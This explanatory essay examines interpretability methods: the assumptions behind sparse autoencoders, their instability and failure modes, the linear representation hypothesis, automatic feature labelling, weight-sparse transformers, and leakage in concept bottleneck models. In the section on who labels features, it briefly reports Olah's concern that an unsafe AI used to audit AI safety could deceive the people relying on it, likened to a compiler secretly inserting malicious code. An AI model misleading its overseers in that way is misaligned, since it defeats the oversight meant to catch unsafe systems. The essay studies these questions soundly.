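Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that with sparse autoencoders "we're not making assumptions about what's there". It is true that nobody tells the tool which features to find. But the tool is itself a small network, and people chose what its training should minimise. In the standard version, this is

loss = |**a** − (*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …)|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

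The first part is the error in reproducing the activations **a** from the directions **d**. The second part penalises the strengths *f*, which can't be negative, and the researcher sets *λ* to decide how much sparsity matters. The tool calculates each strength by taking a weighted sum of the activations and setting any negative result to zero. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

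Someone who reads the resulting dictionary as a list of the network's features is assuming that:

- each feature is a direction, and features combine by addition
- only a few features are active at once
- a weighted sum and a cut-off are enough to tell whether a feature is present
- the dictionary has about the right number of entries, which the researcher chose in advance
- the features that matter are common enough in the training text to affect the average error

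The first and third assumptions are easy to confuse. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats them separately. It shows that a network can store features as directions that are harder to read with weighted sums than with more complicated methods.

Even when most of these assumptions hold, a sparse autoencoder may not find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 features from a set of 3,200, where each feature was a direction. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. One of those three found only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about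 two thirds of the variation in the data.

In a more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained 71% of the variation, so a researcher couldn't have told them apart from that figure alone. The test was harsher than real use in one way: the number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% in a typical experiment by the same team on Google's Gemma-2-2B.

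*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two other problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones, so the dictionary size a researcher chooses partly determines how fine the categories are. Splitting can still reveal something real. Olah says his team might have expected a single feature for Base64 but found several, partly because English text encoded in Base64 has different patterns from other encoded data.

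Absorption is more misleading. Suppose a network represents the word "lion" with two perpendicular directions, each of strength 1, one for words starting with L and one for lions. An autoencoder that uses both directions incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. If it learns a single direction halfway between them, it can reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41*λ*. Training therefore tends to produce a "lion" feature that includes the L direction, while the feature for words starting with L doesn't activate on "lion". The penalty causes this exception, but someone who trusted the label "starts with L" would conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "lion".

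### Training the same tool twice

A simple check is to train the autoencoder again from different random weights. If it finds what is in the network, it should find roughly the same features both times. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. (They required this both of the direction **d** and of the weights that detect it.)

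Runs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, compared with 42% for runs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose nearest counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

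*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found greater stability across 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. This study used smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose had found makes features more stable, and compared only the features' directions.

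Removing unstable features, which almost never reappeared, worsened GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features, to allow for how seldom they fire. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things, such as fragments of words. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

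The unstable features of one run together covered much the same region of the activations as those of another, which suggests that the runs divide up the same material differently. But the region spans about 60% of the available dimensions, so the agreement is fairly loose.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and used the most reproducible ones as the starting point for new dictionaries. These were more stable than ordinary dictionaries and reconstructed the activations about as well. The method is useful, but it only removes differences between runs. If the penalty makes every run merge "lion" with the letter L, the merged feature will be stable, and the method won't correct it.

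Whether it matters that two runs disagree depends on how the results will be used. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a complex system has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these is the only correct level. Paulo and Belrose likewise suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations. That is enough for someone who wants to change a network's behaviour and can check the result, but not for someone who hopes to list every feature in a model and confirm that none is dangerous, because another run might have found a feature that this one missed.

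### What it finds in a random network

Another check is to use the tool on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained autoencoders on the randomized models, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they gave the language model texts with certain words marked and asked whether those words activated the feature.

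For the largest model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. In a control, the trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a word appeared, so no word looked the same twice. Label scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

The control suggests that each word still has its own pattern, which is also the explanation for the probes that worked on random copies of BERT. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "serendipitous", and the label "the word *serendipitous*" will be correct. But the label describes the text and doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

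The dictionaries did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they continued to respond to one word or a few. The gap in label scores was also larger for smaller models, and earlier work on chess-playing networks had found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained ones. So a good label score can't rule out that an autoencoder has only found patterns in the input, though the test doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing else.

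Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they kept each direction in the dictionary close to its random starting point, with a similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma-2-2B, this version's labels scored 0.87 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. On a test of whether changing features can edit one fact about a city without disturbing others, it scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72.

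These directions are less random than they sound, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that started perpendicular to a real feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another design the variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so training does improve the directions. But the usual tests barely distinguish a dictionary that was free to learn from one that wasn't. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

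### Days of the week on a circle

Some disagreement between runs may come from features that aren't single directions. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Since strengths can't be negative, an autoencoder needs at least three directions to reproduce the whole circle, for example at 0°, 120° and 240°. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° work just as well, with almost the same penalty. Each direction in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other, which is a similarity of 0.5. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, two runs that both reproduced the whole circle would count as sharing no features.

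A large enough dictionary can also use a separate feature for each day. The reconstruction is again accurate, but the list of features no longer shows that Sunday is next to Monday.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found curves or surfaces for days, colours, temperatures and years, among others. When they moved the activations gradually from the position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does. They then trained autoencoders of five designs, and all five spread each shape over many overlapping features, more than its dimensions require. Most of the autoencoders had some features for a year's last digit and others for its decade.

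The researchers suggest grouping features after training by which ones tend to fire together and which exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour without labels. It also found a shape they hadn't known about, which represents how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. They call the method "a workaround, not a solution", partly because many features respond to more than one thing.

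Different designs also miss different things. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out where in the space of activations a feature can be active under each design, and therefore what each design can isolate:

| Design | Where a feature can be active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (cut-off at zero) | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest |
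| JumpReLU (learned cut-off) | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest |
| TopK | In wedges spreading out from the centre | They differ in angle and have equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE (their own design) | Near a learned point | They are far enough apart |

Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3. A feature with a flat boundary can isolate the last one by firing above 2.5, but any such feature that fires for the middle one must also fire for at least one of its neighbours.

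Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, using a score that is 1 when a feature fires for every point in a concept and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could. In another test, the concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK reproduced each concept well only when *k* was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, so no small *k* worked for all of them.

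SpaDE did better on both tests, but the researchers had designed it for these two difficulties. They don't claim it is the best design, and they point out that it will fail where distance doesn't separate concepts. Their claim that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all" may be too strong, since a dictionary that reproduces the activations accurately must preserve a circle in some form. But a researcher who reads the features one at a time may never notice the circle.

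### Is the linear representation hypothesis still credible?

Sparse autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify a method, such as a sparse autoencoder, without testing the hypothesis itself.

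Whether it is true depends on the version. The strong version says that every feature a network uses is a direction. The days of the week are one counterexample. Another comes from an older type of network, which stored an item's position in a list using the size of the activations instead of their direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models like today's.

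The weak version is that some features are directions. Plenty of evidence supports this, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the location of places. But Lee and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine a result that would refute it. It also doesn't help predict whether the next feature will be a direction. In two models, for instance, researchers found linear representations for relations common in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rare ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

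Olah's position is harder to classify. He told the podcast that a feature with several dimensions "still seems like a linear representation" to him. This is reasonable if "linear" means that features occupy separate subspaces and add up. But using an autoencoder with one direction per feature requires the stronger assumption that each feature has only one dimension, so evidence for the broader claim doesn't fully support the tool. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

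Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who makes such a claim should specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the data. The definition matters because, for example, Othello-GPT's representation of the board looks linear or non-linear depending on the labels. The place matters because the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, where the model computes scores for the next word as weighted sums of its activations, yet people often cite them in support of work on middle layers.

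### Who names the features?

Because a dictionary often has tens of thousands of features or more, researchers usually have a language model label them. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. Another copy of the model then read the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones those were.

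Average accuracy was 90% for the best ordinary autoencoder. In a similar test by Paulo and Belrose on Pythia, the average was 72%, and a quarter of the labels scored below 62%. Guessing would give 50%. The studies used different models and methods, so the difference may not mean that labelling has improved.

Olah told the podcast that automatic labels are often true but too general, and this type of test is bad at detecting such labels. Suppose a feature fires only for country names in court citations, but its label is "legal text". All 50 texts that set off the feature are legal, so the label is correct for all of them. The other 50 are random, and if one of them is legal, the label is correct for 49. The label scores 99%, although it would be wrong about nearly all the other text in a court ruling. A better test would include legal texts that don't set off the feature.

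The label also depends on the concepts of whoever writes it. A language model learned to describe things from human writing, so it will tend to offer a human category even where the network's own category is slightly different. The people who first labelled the discs in Othello-GPT black and white did the same. Labelling features one at a time adds another bias, because a sensible description of "Tuesday" doesn't show that the network arranges the days of the week in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting single directions can lead people to see a meaning that isn't there.

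Olah wants people to understand neural networks, and he doesn't quite like having another network understand them for him. He compares this to mathematicians not accepting a proof by computer, and admits that it may partly be a matter of taste. But he also worries that an unsafe AI system could mislead people who use it to check whether AI systems are safe. He compares this to a compiler containing malicious code that it secretly inserts into the next compiler. In 2024 he didn't think this was a big concern yet, and his team was already using Claude to label features.

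### Working with a theory that may be wrong

Olah knows the linear representation hypothesis might be false, but he defends pursuing it hard anyway, which he sees as central to what Kuhn called normal science. He thinks society benefits when different people are almost irrationally committed to different ideas, because when an idea fails, everyone knows somebody really tried to make it work.

He credits his colleague Tom Henighan for the comparison with the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. He adds that designing an experiment to disprove the theory is surprisingly hard.

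The history supports his view that a wrong theory can be useful. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to work out the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine. He compared caloric to water driving a mill and wrongly assumed that all of it came out at the other end, when in fact an engine turns some of the heat into work. He still correctly concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold parts, and physicists use this result today. But they could sort the good conclusions from the bad only after they had a better theory.

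Some conclusions in interpretability depend on the method's assumptions more than others. If researchers push Claude's activations along a direction and it writes insecure code, the effect is real whether or not features are directions. But if they search a dictionary of features and find none for deception, that result depends on nearly all of the tool's assumptions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes a related point about small artificial examples, where a dictionary may contain information about a concept even when no single feature fires for every instance of it. Olah compares autoencoders to telescopes that so far show only a small fraction of the stars, and wonders what it would mean for safety if some of the rest stayed invisible.

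In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda instead says that researchers can start from hypotheses and still be surprised. He recommends having at least two in mind and expecting them all to be wrong. He thinks someone with no idea what is going on will struggle to notice anything surprising. But he also says his most productive work has come from fairly undirected exploration when he was confused.

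This seems right about people, and Nanda's own work on Othello-GPT is a good example. But an open mind isn't enough if the tool can't produce a surprising result. A standard sparse autoencoder will return a list of directions whatever the network contains. If the autoencoder represents the days of the week with seven separate features, each with a sensible label, the result seems to support the hypothesis that features are directions. The researchers who found the circle had to look at the activations in another way.

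Even researchers who want to be humble about neural networks need some assumptions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if a method allows any relation between a network and an explanation, it will fit every explanation to every network. But researchers can choose weaker assumptions, as long as these still rule something out. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, assume that activations are sums of points on curves or surfaces with few dimensions. A direction is the case where the curve is a straight line, so they can still find directions, but they can also discover that a feature isn't one.

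Researchers can also state which assumptions a conclusion needs and try to make them fail. For a sparse autoencoder, this could mean retraining it from a second random start, on a randomised copy of the network, and with a design meant to find a different shape. Each dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so these checks are practical for small models. They are much harder for the largest dictionaries, which Olah said in 2024 were starting to get expensive to train even once.

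## What happens when people design the structure in advance?

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder leave the network as it is and assume that only a few of its features are active at a time. They can also train a network in a way that forces this to be true. This is an example of imposed structure, a constraint on architecture or training meant to make a network compute in a form people chose. If the constraint works, researchers have much less to discover afterwards, because they already decided how the network would be organised.

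Olah doubts that designing the structure in advance works for sparsity, one of the most popular constraints. A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero, or if few of its neurons fire at once. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that research on sparse networks "feels very principled" but, as far as he can tell, hasn't worked out that well. He thinks superposition makes a network a folded-up version of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and only a few connections. On this view, training already searches through sparse networks, more efficiently than people could. It also folds the result into dense grids of weights, which graphics processors multiply quickly.

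Like Sutton's Bitter Lesson, this claim is about performance. Someone who wants a network they can understand might accept worse performance.

### Setting nearly all the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this trade at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each grid and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights in use and usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived, so a neuron might read from only a handful of 2,048 possible places.

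The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the last position in the text.

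Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates them. But after 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, and the model should wrongly treat the nested list as flat. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the model made it, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that they understood the circuit than its size is, because the prediction could have failed.

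However, the team chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Even in these models, some neurons still respond to several things, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making it larger without adding non-zero weights improves both readability and prediction, but the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

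So far, Olah is right about performance, and partly for the reason he gave. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but zeros scattered through a block save them little work. Gao and colleagues don't expect networks like theirs to ever be as efficient as dense ones. A later post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train special models a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

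The sparse models might still help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

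### Is a small circuit a true one?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication for the Anthropic Fellows Program, sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three English tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. The author then checked whether the circuits described what the models were doing.

In one test, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model of English does this, but a search over which parts to delete still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten parts.

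Another task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in these same-gender sentences.

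These searches set deleted parts to zero. Gao and colleagues had instead replaced them with their average activations, which the author suspects would have given more faithful circuits here. The author blames the search method rather than sparse training. But the smaller circuits were the main evidence that sparse training helps, and it isn't clear how much of the difference would remain with a better search.

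In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. In two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the rules held up reliably for 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The figure for OpenAI's code model was 15%. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but by this test most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

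Removing weights after training may not help at all. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, so the network looked better organised. But the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, grew slightly, from an average of 15.0% of the network's parts to between 15.6% and 15.8%. Zhang removed a much smaller share of the weights than Gao and colleagues did, and from a different kind of network, so timing may not be the only reason the results differ.

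### Letting only a few neurons fire

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to read by changing the last step of each neuron's calculation. They called the new step a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

output of neuron *i* = *x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + …)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is far above the others, but it is split when several neurons have high inputs. With inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron outputs 3.79. With inputs of 4, 4, 0 and 0, the first two output only 1.96 each. This favors giving a feature its own neuron instead of spreading it over several.

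As intended, the change made more neurons respond to a single recognisable concept, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to see by hiding others. To keep the models' performance, they had added a step that rescales the layer's output, which could make weak signals strong enough for later layers to use. A researcher who looks only at what activates a neuron most strongly would miss those signals.

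Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, make the same criticism of SoLU and use a stricter rule. Each layer of their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, and for every token the model keeps the eight strongest and sets the rest to exactly zero. They trained it on short children's stories and measured how well automatic labels predicted when its neurons would fire, using a score on which guessing would get 0.5.

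| Model | Neurons per layer | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equally wide | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model that predicted text equally well, a small increase compared with what sparse weights require. The model is tiny, and nobody knows whether the same would hold for a large one. The scoring also favoured examples that activated a neuron strongly, which is the weakness that SoLU exposed. The researchers partly addressed this by examining 20 random neurons at several levels of activation, and they found that each had a specific meaning.

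A readable network can also be used to test tools that study ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues knew which direction each neuron writes to, so they could check whether a sparse autoencoder found those directions. The closest matches had an average similarity of only 0.465, where 1 means the same direction. A related tool that learned to imitate the whole layer, not just its output, reached 0.709.

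More recent work suggests that ordinary neurons may be less of a problem than people thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. If this finding holds, researchers may not always need a special architecture to trace circuits through neurons.

### Making a network name its reasons

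Sparsity constrains only the form of a network's features, while a concept bottleneck model also fixes their meaning. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. The first part of the network scores ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part receives only those scores and predicts the grade. A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score, and the grade will change.

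They also trained a model to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- independently, with the second part learning from the true concepts
- in sequence, with the second part learning from the first part's scores
- jointly, with both parts learning at once to reduce a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and the answer

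| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| In sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The constraint doesn't reduce accuracy on the x-rays, and joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost on the birds. But a jointly trained network can get its accuracy in a way that defeats the purpose of the bottleneck.

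### How a score can carry a second message

The first part usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, not a plain yes or no. Suppose a model has just one concept, "bone spur", and has to predict whether arthritis is severe. In these four x-rays, spurs are useless for predicting severity, because half the knees with spurs are severe and so are half of those without:

| X-ray | Bone spur? | Severe? | Score for "bone spur" |
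|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| D | No | No | 0.05 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model is always right about spurs. But the second part can learn that scores near 0.95 and 0.25 mean severe arthritis, while those near 0.75 and 0.05 mean mild. It then gets every answer right, although knowing only whether spurs are present would have given it a 50% chance. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information beyond whether spurs are present.

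Leakage also makes corrections misleading. If a doctor confirms that x-ray C has no spur by changing its spur score from 0.25 to 0, the model's prediction will probably switch from severe to mild, even though a score of 0.25 already meant no spur.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee model by giving it only one concept at a time. A model given the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to its error of 0.42 with all ten concepts. A single score therefore gave the second part of the model far more information than the true concept could. The independently trained model did about as well as the true concept allowed.

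Leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only pictures of other digits. The right answer was always no, so the true concepts were useless for any other task. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using just the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores vary with how much each digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which helps identify the digit.

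### Repairs that only partly work

The digit experiment shows that training the concept scores before the final task doesn't keep extra information out of them. Mahinpei and colleagues tried two other fixes. They added an unlabelled slot to hold whatever the named concepts missed, but it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named scores still carried extra information. They also tried concept whitening, which makes the concepts' representations uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

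Allowing only "yes" or "no" for each concept greatly reduces the room for leakage but doesn't eliminate it when there are many concepts. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million patterns, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

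*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a similar result for graded scores. If ordinary image features can separate the classes, enough random concepts will usually separate them too. As a fix, the paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree, with a separate set of concepts at each branch. The number of random concepts needed is then multiplied by the number of branching points. But the theorem covers only random concepts, and trained ones may carry extra information more efficiently.

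Other researchers have tried to remove the causes of leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace part of the problem to concept lists that are too short, which leave the network with useful information that no listed concept covers. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report that randomly switching off neurons lets them get graded scores without leakage.

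Repairs are also hard to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. The original design scored 0.052, and two later designs scored about twice that. A fourth looks best by this measure, at 0.002, but only because it bypasses the bottleneck, predicting the answer from the image without needing its concepts.

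Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting a model to its concepts can substantially reduce its accuracy. This is a reasonable defence if people mainly want accurate answers, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the model's grade depended on a bone spur.

### Three failures in one bird classifier

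Imposed structure can fail in three ways, and the bird classifier may show all three. First, it can reduce performance. With independent training, the bottleneck raises the error from 17.5% to 24.0%, either because the 112 concepts don't capture everything that distinguishes 200 species or because the network mispredicts some of the concepts.

The second failure is that the network can satisfy the constraint while working around it. Joint training lowers the error to 19.9% because, Koh and colleagues explain, it lets the model adjust the concepts to improve its answers. Given the x-ray results, some of this improvement probably comes from leakage.

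The third is that a label can be reassuring but false. The bird models get about 97% of the concepts right, but this doesn't prove that they recognise black wings or hooked beaks. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so a crow whose wings are out of sight still counts as having black wings. A network could therefore recognise the crow first and infer the wings from the species, which is the reverse of the intended order. It would score perfectly on "black wings" without detecting wings in the photograph, even with no leakage.

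Margeloiu and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they mapped which pixels affected the score for wing pattern, the map highlighted the whole bird, and the score for leg colour didn't seem to depend on the legs. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit this kind of model.

Each failure needs its own test. Researchers can detect lost performance by comparing the model with an ordinary network, and leakage by comparing the model's scores with the true concepts. To catch a false label, they need pictures in which the concept and the species don't appear together, such as a crow with its wings hidden or painted white.

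The same distinction applies to sparsity. Making a transformer's weights sparse mainly reduces its performance, while SoLU may have left the network a way around the constraint. A neat circuit that misdescribes its model is a false label.

### The case for building it in

The best-known argument for designing a model's structure in advance comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In a 2019 paper, she urged people to stop trying to explain the black-box models used for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, and to use models that are interpretable from the start.

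Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group their case is in.

She also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. It is a trade secret and can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found that a short list of rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

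- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences
- of any age, with more than three previous offences

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check these rules and notice a wrong number of offences, whereas an error in one of COMPAS's many inputs could easily go unnoticed. People can also argue about whether it is fair to use age at all.

Rudin expects such models to exist in other areas because many different models often fit noisy data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She therefore suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model would work equally well.

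Rudin's objection applies to much of the work on large language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classifies mechanistic interpretability as a way of explaining models after training, which is what she warns against. For example, Anthropic's stand-in for its 18-layer model often picked a different next token than the model did. Researchers can reduce this problem by intervening on the original model, but they can't yet give a complete explanation that a court or hospital could rely on.

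Rudin's argument is strongest when the inputs already mean something to people, like ages and previous offences. Pixels and tokens don't, so someone has to train a network to extract the concepts first, and leakage can occur at this step. Rudin's own group developed concept whitening, one of the repairs that failed for Mahinpei and colleagues. Nobody has found a short list of rules that would let a computer hold a conversation or write software.

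Knee x-rays are an encouraging middle case. The independently trained model has to extract its concepts from pixels, yet it is as accurate as an ordinary network, and the single-concept test found little sign of leakage. This is probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. Bird species are not defined by the list of 112 attributes, and on that task the independent model is clearly less accurate than an ordinary network.

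### Starting from an algorithm

People can give a network a complete method instead of naming concepts, and then let training adjust that method. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) does this for recognising textures such as brick or grass. The researchers set the initial weights so that the network carries out a known algorithm, which measures how strongly an image matches small wave patterns of different sizes and directions, and then averages the results. This suits textures because different patches of grass have similar averages.

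Many earlier networks borrowed their layout from an algorithm, but ordinary training could then move the weights anywhere. The layout would still resemble the algorithm while the trained network did something else. Zhang and colleagues call this the algorithmic alignment gap. To keep it small, they limit how far training can move the weights from their starting values:

‖Θ − Θ₀‖ ≤ *R*

Here Θ₀ is the list of initial weights, Θ is the list after training, and *R* is the greatest distance allowed between them. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a smaller *R* gives a tighter limit on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. This limit is proportional to *R*/√*M*, where *M* is the number of training images, so halving *R* reduces it as much as quadrupling *M*.

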